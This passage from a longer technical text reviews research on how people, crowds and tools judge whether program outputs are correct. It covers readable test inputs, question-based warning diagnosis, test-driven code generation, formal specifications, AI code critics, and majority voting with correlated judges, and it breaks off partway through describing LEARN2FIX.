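The word "software" contains seven pairs of neighbouring letters. Their probabilities are 0.090 for "so", 0.108 for "of", 0.179 for "ft", 0.023 for "tw", 0.188 for "wa", 0.104 for "ar" and 0.227 for "re". The word's score is the eighth root of their product (about 0.00000018), which is 0.143. The string "0NytRV8*" contains pairs that never occur in the novel, so the model estimates their probabilities from how common the individual characters are. Its score is about 0.0002 (Afshan's thesis gives 0.0005), hundreds of times lower.

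The generator first looks for any string that runs the target branch. It then changes the string to raise its score, accepting only changes that still run the branch. The more readable strings therefore cover the same branches as the random ones. The generator stops after 100,000 attempts.

One of the methods removes each underscore from a string, capitalises the letter after it, and puts everything else in lower case. The ordinary generator produced `#qp}^bkJ';_ir9`, while the one with the score produced `inererof_yo`. Most people could work out fairly quickly that the second string should become `inererofYo`, even though "inererof" isn't a word. The thesis gives the correct output for the first string as `#qp}^bkJ';Ir9`, which is wrong because the method would make the J lower case.

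Afshan tested the approach on 17 methods with the same kind of experiment. People answered faster for ten of them and were not significantly slower for any. For the underscore method, the average time for a correct answer fell from 33 to 16 seconds, and the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 90%.

The thesis reports that accuracy improved significantly for three methods and got significantly worse for none, but the second claim looks wrong. The published significance levels match a test that compares correct answers with all answers, when it should compare them with incorrect ones. This makes real differences look like chance. For the method that checks email addresses, accuracy fell from 90% with random strings to 72% with word-like ones. With about 250 answers of each kind, that is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for each person giving several answers. As with the chemical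 numbers, the reason is probably that a string that looks a bit like an address takes more careful reading than one that obviously isn't.

Readable inputs can miss faults that random ones would expose, but in Afshan's experiment the difference was small. Word-like strings exposed 1,101 of 1,308 artificial faults, and random strings exposed 1,123. The word-like strings did slightly worse for four methods and better for none. But these faults were small changes to the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and the result may not hold for a program that fails on, say, an unmatched quotation mark. Barr and colleagues describe nonsense strings as good for finding corner cases and realistic ones as better at getting deep into a program. A tester could therefore use random inputs to look for crashes, which a computer can detect, and keep readable ones for outputs that a person has to judge.

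A later paper, *An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests' Context-aware Inputs* (2024), objects that the score doesn't account for what an input is for. If a method has a parameter called `email`, the most readable input is an email address, not something that resembles a word from *Moby Dick*. The paper uses a language model to take the code into account.

### Reducing a warning to one question

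Some tools look for bugs by analysing code without running it. When such a tool can't prove that a program is safe, it issues a warning, and a person has to work out whether the bug is real. The tool has usually proved most of what it needs by then, but the person starts again from the beginning.

In 2012, Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, described a way to ask only about the missing part. In their example, a program adds three numbers, *k*, *i* and *j*, after a loop has finished, and an assertion requires the sum to be greater than 2*n*. The tool has worked out that *k* is at least 0 and that *i* is greater than *n*, but it knows nothing about *j*. If *j* is at least *n*, then

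*k* + *i* + *j* > 0 + *n* + *n* = 2*n*

and the assertion holds. So the tool shows the programmer one question, which is whether *j* is always at least *n* after the loop. The loop adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* + 1, so the answer is yes, and the programmer never has to think about *k*, *i* or the assertion.

This is called abductive inference, which means working back from a conclusion to an assumption that would explain it. If *I* stands for the facts the tool has proved and *φ* for the condition in the assertion, the tool looks for the simplest and most general statement Γ such that

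*I* ∧ Γ ⇒ *φ*

and Γ doesn't contradict *I*. If the programmer confirms that Γ always holds, the warning was mistaken. The tool also looks for a statement Υ such that *I* ∧ Υ ⇒ ¬*φ*. If the programmer confirms that Υ can happen, the bug is real. The tool estimates which of the two questions is easier and begins with that one. After a "no" it has learned something new, and it uses this to work out another question.

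This can save a lot of work. One warning in their experiment was about `chroot`, a standard Unix program. To settle it by reading the code, a person had to track four possible results of another function and the conditions that lead to each. One of the researchers spent about half an hour on it. The tool's question was whether a certain variable is always greater than zero after a loop, which a reader can answer from three lines of code.

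For the experiment, Dillig and colleagues hired professional programmers online and kept the 49 who passed three simple check questions. The programmers judged 11 warnings, five about real bugs and six mistaken, in programs of 66 to 363 lines. Each programmer judged about half by reading the code and the rest by answering the tool's questions. The first two rows of the table are averages calculated from the results for each warning.

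| | Reading the code | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (a real bug judged to be a mistaken warning) | 53% | 8% |
| False alarms (a mistaken warning judged to be a real bug) | 49% | 8% |
| "I don't know" | 16% | 2% |
| Average time | 293 seconds | 55 seconds |

Misses and false alarms both fell steeply, so the programmers had become better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones (a higher *d′*, in signal detection terms), not just more suspicious or more trusting.

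The size of the gain depends partly on how hard the warnings were to judge. Most people who gave a definite answer after reading the code were wrong, so these were cases in which the code tends to mislead. Six of the 11 programs came from the researchers' own collection, and the researchers had cut the real programs down to the relevant parts. The tool also treats every answer from the programmer as correct, so a mistaken "yes" to the question about *j* would have closed the warning permanently.

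Most importantly, somebody had already written the assertion. The questions help a person decide whether the code satisfies it, but not whether the sum should be greater than 2*n*.

### Judging a few tests instead of the code

When a person asks an AI for code, the request itself may be unclear. Suppose they ask for a function that accepts "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The function should accept "aa_bb", but it's hard to say whether it should accept "aa_bb_cc".

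*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that chooses which tests to show the user. A language model writes several versions of a function and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and picks the test that divides the versions most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. If two of five versions pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is 0, and approving the test would rule out no versions. The user marks the chosen test as right or wrong, and TiCoder discards the versions inconsistent with that answer.

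In the experiment, 15 programmers, most from universities, each did three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants had to find the correct one or say there was none.

| What participants did first | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
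| Marked two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Wrote the expected outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Participants also found the work less demanding with either kind of test. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers removed one or two of the five. But that alone would raise the success rate of a random guess only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Each row is based on only about 15 attempts, a very small sample.

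Participants made more errors when writing an expected output than when judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the tool showed the list [1, 2, 4, 6] and the answer 0, everybody accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer, about half of them wrote 3, overlooking that 0 was also missing. The tool then deleted the only correct program because its output was not 3. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore want users to be able to skip a question.

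This could mean that people judge answers better than they write them, or only that they tend to agree with whatever they are shown. The researchers suspected that some would also have accepted a suggested answer of 3. In another task, though, the tool suggested two wrong answers, and everyone who saw them rejected both.

A few questions may be enough when the request is simple. In an earlier version of the work, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), a simulated user saw an average of 1.5 to 1.7 tests before one matched the intended behaviour. The tasks were short exercises that came with a correct solution, and the simulated user never made a mistake.

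Later projects have tried the same idea with people who can't read code. *FlowCheck* (2026) lets users state rules about what they can see in a web application, such as its buttons and where information goes after somebody enters it. A language model can write the rules too, but a fixed procedure, rather than the model, checks whether they hold.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

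If a programmer writes an exact statement of what a function must do, a computer can check a proof that the function does it for every input, whereas a test covers only one. Nobody has to read the proof, but somebody still has to decide whether the statement matches what the user meant.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A program can be proved correct for one reading and be useless to someone who wanted the other. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

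Experts can overlook gaps even in very short statements. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that are in both lists. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't also require the result to include every shared element. The "right" assertion about `common` that Kaufman and Murali used has the same gap.

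An automatic check found this gap. It starts from an example with a known answer, such as the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which share [2, 3]. It then changes the answer, for instance to an empty list, and tests whether the specification rejects it. This specification accepts it. The share of changed answers that a specification rejects measures how complete it is. In the full evaluation, the same method found three specifications that the reviewers had labelled wrongly and two more with copying errors they had missed. A person only has to confirm that [2, 3] is right, which is much easier than seeing what two lines of logic leave out. But the check can only find gaps that affect the chosen examples.

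On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the formal language Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked:

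1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The 17 million lines compile without errors.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly that formal statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers did the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the theorem with the statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main results rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

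Only the first item depended on people understanding what the mathematics means. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes it as the claim that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers, has a real part of ½.

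That sentence is short, but its meaning depends on how the zeta function is defined. According to its documentation, Mathlib assigns the function a value at 1, though mathematically it has none there. If that value were 0, the number 1 would count as a zero with a real part of 1. Unless the formal hypothesis excluded that point, it would then be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, so a reviewer has to know to check for this.

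Reviewers can also test a definition by using it to prove facts that mathematicians already know. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2 and satisfies Euler's product formula, which links the function to the prime numbers. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass both tests.

Most software lacks an agreed, public statement of what it should do. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and anyone can inspect its formal statement in Mathlib, but a shop's discount rule may be known only to the manager. If a language model writes both the formal specification of that rule and the program, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed even though the program is wrong.

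*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a way to catch such mistakes without a person. A language model writes the specification separately in two formal languages, and the method accepts it only if another program proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch a mistake made in only one version. It is less likely to help with an ambiguous request such as "remove duplicates", because the model may well interpret it the same way both times. For such requests, a person still has to look at an output like [1, 2, 3, 4] and judge whether it is what was intended.

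### Advice from an AI

An AI can also comment on an output before a person judges it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code written by other models. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to ones written by people in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

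Today's critics presumably find more bugs than the models of 2024 did, but imaginary bugs are still a problem when errors are rare. Suppose that a person as accurate as the programmers in the assertion experiment judges the 1,000 outputs from the earlier example, 100 of which are incorrect. If a critic objects to 80% of the incorrect outputs and 20% of the correct ones (invented figures), it raises 80 justified objections and 180 mistaken ones. The table compares three ways of deciding.

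| Who decides | Errors caught, out of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 49 | 234 |
| The critic alone | 80 | 180 |
| The person, looking only at the outputs the critic objects to | 39 | 47 |

In the last row, the person rejects far fewer correct outputs but catches fewer errors than without help, because they disbelieve half of the critic's justified objections and never look at the 20 errors the critic missed. The example assumes that an objection doesn't make the person better at seeing the error. A good critique should make them better at it, so its value depends on whether it helps the reader tell a real problem from an imaginary one.

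Explanations don't automatically improve judgments. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants given incomplete explanations were more confident but no more accurate. Confidence also rose with TiCoder, from 13.5 to about 16 on a 20-point scale, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. It was about the same whether participants judged tests or wrote outputs, even though their performance improved a lot when they judged tests and less when they wrote outputs. People's confidence after getting help is therefore a poor measure of whether it helped.

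Advice seems more promising when it includes something the reader can check. *TerzoN* is a tool that generates tests and shows the results from three kinds of oracle side by side. In a randomised trial with 14 professional engineers, those who used it exposed 72% more bugs than those who used a popular existing tool. The trial was small, and some of the improvement may have come from the tests TerzoN generates rather than from how it displays results.

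For the wrong assertion about `common`, the most useful advice might be the counterexample with the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Before anyone sees the advice, a computer can confirm that the function returns [1] and that the assertion fails, which would filter out many imaginary bugs. The reader then only has to decide whether [1] is the right answer. Kaufman and Murali didn't test this kind of help.

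## Does asking several people remove the errors?

A majority vote among several people removes most careless mistakes but keeps the mistakes that most people make. In one experiment, five votes per assertion gave the right answer for 93% of simple assertions, but 20 votes still gave the wrong answer for two of seven hard ones. Statistical methods can give better judges more weight without an answer key, but they can favour the wrong judges when people share a misunderstanding. Voting also cannot determine who is right when people disagree because they want the program to do different things.

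### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each judge has the same probability *p* of being right about an output, and one judge's mistakes have no connection with another's. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

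| One judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Adding judges makes the majority verdict more likely to be right if each judge has a better than 50% chance of being right, and less likely if each has a worse than 50% chance. The bottom row is for the wrong assertion about `common`, which only 10% of Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected. A majority of five would have a 1% chance of catching it.

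Voting can leave errors in place even when judges are accurate on average. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time about eight outputs and 20% of the time about two others, so their average is 80%. Five independent judges who were right 80% of the time about every output would reach 94% by majority vote. Five of these judges reach only 81%, because the majority is almost always right about the first eight outputs and nearly always wrong about the other two. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that a majority approaches certainty only if mistakes behave like random noise, which they do in some fields and not in others.

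Instead of following the majority, a team could reject an output if at least two of five judges object. The table shows the results of both rules for judges with the average error rates of Kaufman and Murali's programmers, assuming that the judges' mistakes are independent and that every assertion is equally hard.

| Rule for rejecting an assertion | Wrong assertions caught | Right assertions rejected |
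|---|---|---|
| One person objects, out of one | 49% | 26% |
| At least three object, out of five | 48% | 11% |
| At least two object, out of five | 80% | 39% |

The majority rule removes more than half of the false alarms but catches no more errors. The looser rule catches far more errors but also raises more false alarms, so it suits work in which missing an error does serious harm. Real groups would gain less, because the number of people who misjudge an assertion varies widely from one assertion to another.

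### Twenty votes on each assertion

The fullest test of voting on software is CrowdOracles, in which Pastore and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to judge generated assertions against the documentation. They first accepted anyone who wanted the job. Fifty workers judged each of four tests for Java's Stack class, and 62% of their answers were wrong. The workers recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions, fewer than they would have by answering at random, and voting would have made these results worse.

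The researchers then required a qualification test with two assertions and one expected error message. Workers passed if they could tell which of the three were wrong, even if they couldn't correct them. Twenty qualified workers judged each of 50 simple assertions about the Stack class, 23 of which were wrong. They also judged seven hard assertions from tests of two less familiar Java libraries with real bugs. The workers were wrong on 10% of the simple cases and 31% of the hard ones.

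To combine the answers, the researchers accepted an option if at least 60% of workers chose it and otherwise recorded no decision. They also tried stricter thresholds and drew random subsets of the 20 answers to see how smaller groups would have done.

| Assertions | Votes and threshold | Decided correctly | No decision | Decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 votes, 60% | 93% | 3% | 4% |
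| Simple | 20 votes, 60% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Hard | 5 votes, 60% | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Hard | 20 votes, 60% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Hard | 20 votes, 90% | 14% | 71% | 14% |

The extra 15 votes turned the few wrong decisions on simple assertions into undecided ones, but changed very little for the hard assertions, where two of the seven decisions were still wrong. Raising the threshold to 90% left five of the seven undecided, one right and one wrong, which means at least 18 of the 20 workers had chosen the same wrong answer for one assertion.

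The 31% error rate combines results for different kinds of assertion, so voting may not work for all of them, even though the overall rate seems low enough. The next table shows how often workers chose the right option for each kind.

| Right option | Simple cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion is correct | 90% | 46% |
| The documentation doesn't say | No such cases | 35% |
| Remove the assertion | 89% | 80% |
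| Replace the assertion | 79% | 50% |

Workers chose exactly the right option on the hard cases only about 51% of the time, weighted by the number of assertions of each kind. The paper's 69% apparently gives credit for some answers that were only partly right. Counting votes helped on simple cases, where most workers were right, but reinforced the error on several hard cases, where most were wrong.

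One hard assertion concerned a table that stores objects under whole-number keys. The test created the table with 174 as the first argument and then asserted that its capacity was 3, which is correct. In Java's standard version, that argument sets the capacity directly, but this library uses it only to estimate the capacity. Workers expected 174 because of what they knew about Java, so a larger group of Java programmers would have made the same mistake.

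When workers recognised a wrong assertion, their replacements were right 87% of the time in the simple cases and 95% in the hard ones, though the 95% figure comes from only 20 replacements.

Each completed test cost $0.15 to $0.20, so five opinions cost a dollar at most. Delay was a bigger problem than cost, because few people passed the qualification test. Five answers took a median of 4 days to arrive, ten took 17 days and fifteen took 26. Unqualified workers had supplied 20 answers in four hours.

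Adriano and van der Hoek (2016), in *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, also collected 20 answers per question, asking Mechanical Turk workers whether particular pieces of code might be related to a failure. The best way of filtering the answers located all eight faults but also flagged 24 lines that were not faulty, about 11% of the code. The researchers chose that filter after seeing the results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new faults.

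### Careless mistakes and shared ones

How much voting helps depends on why people make mistakes, which Sun, Brown and colleagues (2019) investigated in *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd*. Their system, CrowdSpec, asks workers about rules for the order in which a program may call methods, such as whether it must create a set before asking for the set's size. A tool had already predicted whether each of 1,998 rules was true. Three to five workers per rule read the documentation and agreed or disagreed with its prediction, and the majority decided. Workers received $0.40 for every six rules.

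When people only had to pass a qualification test, the majority judged 42% to 52% of the rules correctly, depending on the Java class. The researchers then added checks during the work, which rejected contradictory answers, warned anyone who finished in under a minute, and gave questions with known answers to anyone suspected of clicking at random. Accuracy rose above 93% for every class. The number of votes per rule had hardly changed, so the gain probably came mostly from better individual answers.

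Even an accuracy of 93% is close to what someone would get by answering "false" every time, because only 6% to 9% of the rules were true. A better measure is the share of true rules that the workers and the tool found together, which was 54% to 93%, compared with 40% to 79% for the tool alone.

The researchers read the explanations behind 582 mistakes. In 36% of them, the worker had written something meaningless or repeated the question. In another 18%, the worker gave a correct explanation but pressed the wrong button, perhaps because workers had to say whether they agreed with the tool instead of whether the rule was true. Voting can cancel out both kinds of mistake if different workers make them on different rules. In most of the rest, the worker misunderstood the documentation or the kind of rule, and several people can easily share such a misunderstanding. Whenever the majority wrongly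 overruled the tool, the rule was about one method *never* following another.

CrowdSpec also saved money on two of the classes by stopping once three or four workers agreed. Stopping as soon as three judges agree always gives the same result as counting all five votes, and it takes an average of 3.3 votes if judges are right 90% of the time.

### Letting the judges talk

Three of the researchers had judged every rule themselves to create the ground truth. They worked separately at first, then discussed each rule they disagreed on. On about 16 of the 1,014 rules for one class and 8 of the 600 for another, one person persuaded the other two, so a majority vote would have given a different answer.

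Sun and colleagues conclude that experts are most valuable when they can discuss their judgments. This is plausible, but their figures can't prove it, because they defined the result of the discussion as correct. They describe most of the disagreements as oversights or misunderstandings about what counted as a true rule. In a discussion, an expert who notices an oversight can point it out in a sentence, but in a vote that expert loses if most of the others missed it.

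Short group discussions also made collective answers more accurate in earlier experiments cited by *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Judges can also work in sequence. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second person revised the errors that a first had marked in machine translations, and separate groups of raters then agreed more closely. When the researchers planted false error marks, the second raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in place. A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict may accept it, so it is safer for judges to record their own verdicts before comparing them.

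### What each extra person adds

Several people can check the same outputs to make each verdict more reliable, or different outputs to get more of them checked. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011) studied a mixture of the two in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*. They had 48 new students test the message classifier from the ten-minute experiment described earlier. The students could also see verdicts from 0, 1, 6 or 11 earlier testers, who had each worked for ten minutes.

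| Earlier testers | Errors found by everyone | Errors left | Earlier verdicts that were right | Misses by earlier testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | None given | None |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 88% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 91% | 8.2 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 94% | 6.9 |

The first of the earlier testers found 4.3 errors in ten minutes of work, or about one every two minutes. The next five found about one new error each. The last five found about half a new error each, or roughly one every 22 minutes. Many of them were finding errors that others had already found.

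Six testers left more misses than one because together they judged far more messages, but rarely the same ones, so a wrong approval usually stood. The judgments of 11 testers overlapped more, so the majority could overrule some of the mistakes.

Good judges and good tools could replace some of the extra people. Students who checked the classifier's least confident predictions first found about as many errors as other students who had the support of the next larger group. The researchers left one earlier tester out of the groups because he did almost three times as well as everyone else, and including him would have left the new students with little to do. A team that could identify such a person might not need the other 11.

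### Correcting agreement for chance

Teams that collect several verdicts often report how well the judges agree, using a measure called Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected if each judge gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

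In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled 25 outputs from a language model as "corrected" or "not corrected" and agreed on 84% of them. One used "corrected" 13 times and the other 11 times, so by chance they would both have chosen it for 13/25 × 11/25, or 22.9%, and both chosen "not corrected" for 12/25 × 14/25, or 26.9%. The agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is therefore about 0.498, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or 0.68.

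Kappa can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two judges each reject 5 of 100 outputs, with 2 rejected by both. They agree on 94% of the outputs, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. That low value reflects how little their rejections overlap, but it can easily hide how often they agree overall. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore also reports plain agreement for its human ratings of AI outputs; all three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time.

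Like plain agreement, a high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right.

### Estimating each judge's errors without an answer key

Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement between two judges of mathematical proofs to estimate their error rate, but had to assume that both were equally accurate. With a third judge, that assumption becomes unnecessary. If two judges are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which can be rearranged as

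2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Suppose Ann agrees with Ben and with Carla on 66% of outputs each, while Ben and Carla agree on only 58%. The left side is 0.32 for each pair that includes Ann and 0.16 for Ben and Carla. Multiplying Ann's two values and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. So 2*a* − 1 is 0.8, which means Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 70% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any correct answers. However, the same agreement would also arise if Ann were wrong 90% of the time and Ben and Carla were each wrong 70% of the time, so one has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

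Suppose Ann calls an output incorrect, while Ben and Carla call it correct. A majority vote would accept the output. The probability of these three judgments is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the output is incorrect and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if it is correct. If half of all outputs are incorrect, the probability that this one is incorrect is 62%, so Ann's judgment should override the majority vote. If only 10% are incorrect, the probability is 16%, and the majority is probably right.

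The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, does this for any number of judges and estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two alternating steps. In practice, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. Using that guess, calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the base rate.
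3. Using those rates, calculate the probability that each output is incorrect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Two judges alone don't provide enough information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and started it with 400 human labels.

In step 3, the method multiplies the judges' probabilities, as in the example with Ann. This is valid only if, among outputs with the same true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found the method six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, but its judges were simulated to make mistakes independently.

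Shared mistakes can make the best judge look like the worst. Suppose that Ben and Carla are each still right 70% of the time, but 20 of the 30 mistakes that each makes in 100 outputs are the same. They now agree on 80% of outputs instead of 58%, while their agreement with Ann stays at 66%. The calculation then gives 71% for Ann, the best judge, and 89% for Ben and Carla, because their shared mistakes count as agreement.

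An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. This helps with items that split the judges, but a team can't tell from the votes alone whether most judges got an item right or wrong. For that, it needs some outputs with known answers, including the kind that most people get wrong.

### Shared mistakes about AI outputs

Recent studies give several reasons to expect people to make the same mistakes when they rate AI outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to prefer dense answers with many references, whether or not those references were credible or relevant. A false answer with many references could therefore mislead several evaluators for the same reason.

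Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well 80 people understood the text that some models write while working on a problem. In each of 50 questions, people saw one marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. The researchers determined the right answer by deleting earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the marked sentence again. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On half of the questions, at least 40 of the 80 people chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions.

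80 opinions were more accurate than one, but when people widely agreed, they were still wrong more often than right. For one of the two models, individuals were right 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The task was unusual because people had to work out how a model uses its own text, something they had probably never had feedback on. They may share fewer mistakes when they check a calculation or a summary.

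*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting in cancer diagnosis. Individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majorities 70.5%. Majorities would have been right 75.6% of the time if individuals' mistakes had been independent, so voting achieved only about a third of its possible gain. It achieved about three-quarters among people who had AI advice during the task, whose remaining mistakes were less alike. In that group, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and majorities 82.6%, compared with 84.9% if mistakes had been independent. Advice that is often wrong may not have the same effect, because everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

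A simple formula shows why extra votes stop helping. If ρ is the average correlation between whether one judge is right and whether another is, then *N* judges are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This follows from the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). With a correlation of 0.3, 20 judges are worth three, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3.

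Adding language models to the panel may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine of them were worth about two independent votes, and Li, Yu and Li (2026) also found about two for a panel of 32 in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* Using models from several companies doesn't reliably fix this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found models from different providers about as correlated as models from the same one.

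Choosing different people may reduce errors more than adding similar ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five experts were highly accurate at recognising AI-written articles, while four nonexperts did about as well as chance. Adding more nonexperts like these would barely improve accuracy.

The same people usually rate many outputs, which creates another kind of dependence. One strict rater can lower the scores of a hundred answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that ignoring this dependence makes differences between AI models look much more certain than they are, and it advises having more people rate each output.

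### Disagreement that isn't error

All of these methods assume that each output has one right verdict. Harman and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable for software in general, because engineers and users may differ about what counts as correct behaviour. They encountered this problem at Meta when testing interactions between users, where the right behaviour for one user can contradict the right behaviour for another. For example, someone who deletes a message may want it removed from the recipient's phone, while the recipient expects to keep it. If seven out of ten testers side with the sender, the other three haven't made a mistake, and the team has learned only what those ten people prefer.

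In CrowdSpec, some workers called a rule true because breaking it would be bad programming practice. The researchers counted 24 such answers as mistakes, because they had defined a true rule as one that a program can't break without causing an error. A team writing a style guide might have preferred the workers' definition.

The Dawid–Skene method would treat a tester who consistently sides with the recipient as inaccurate and give that tester less weight. The problem is worse with creative work. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when people rating AI-written stories agree little more than they would by chance, the majority view mostly reflects who happened to take part. It recommends reporting the range of preferences instead of a single winner.

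A program still has to do one thing or the other when somebody deletes a message. For practical purposes, Harman and colleagues suggest letting whoever wrote the code change decide. That determines whether the test passes, but that person may not know what users want.

Asking judges for their reasons can help separate a difference in aims from a mistake, but reasons are hard to classify too. When two CrowdSpec researchers independently sorted workers' explanations into types of mistake, their agreement (kappa) was 0.49 for one Java class and only 0.26 for another.

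## Can a program learn to judge from a few human verdicts?

A program can learn to recognise one known bug from 20 yes-or-no answers. In an experiment with 552 faulty programs, the trained oracle judged about 89% of tests correctly for the typical program. But the answers came from a corrected copy of each program instead of a person, and a single wrong answer among the 20 made the oracle noticeably worse. A language model can judge outputs without this training, and a small sample of human verdicts can be used to correct its average error, though the result will still contain any mistakes in those verdicts.

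### Starting from one failing test

Researchers were training programs to act as oracles before language models became common. Fontes and Gay (2021) reviewed 22 such studies in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*. Nearly all the studies relied on labelled examples, and Fontes and Gay warn that collecting enough of these can take a lot of human work.

Böhme, Geethal and Pham (2019) tried to use far fewer labels in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*. Their tool, LEARN2FIX, starts when a user reports an input that makes a program give a wrong answer. It then asks the user about similar inputs and learns to predict the user's replies.

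Their example is a C program that takes the three sides of a triangle. It should return 1 if all sides are equal, 2 if exactly two are equal, 3 if none are, and 4 if no such triangle exists. The programmer tested for three equal sides with `a == b == c`. C evaluates `a == b` first, which gives 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they aren't, and then compares that result with `c`. For the sides 2, 2 and 2, the program compares 1 with 2 and reports only two equal sides. For 2, 2 and 1, it compares 1 with 1 and reports three equal sides.

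LEARN2FIX works as follows:

1. Start with the reported failure, here (2, 2, 2). With only this test to learn from, the first version of the oracle calls every test a failure.
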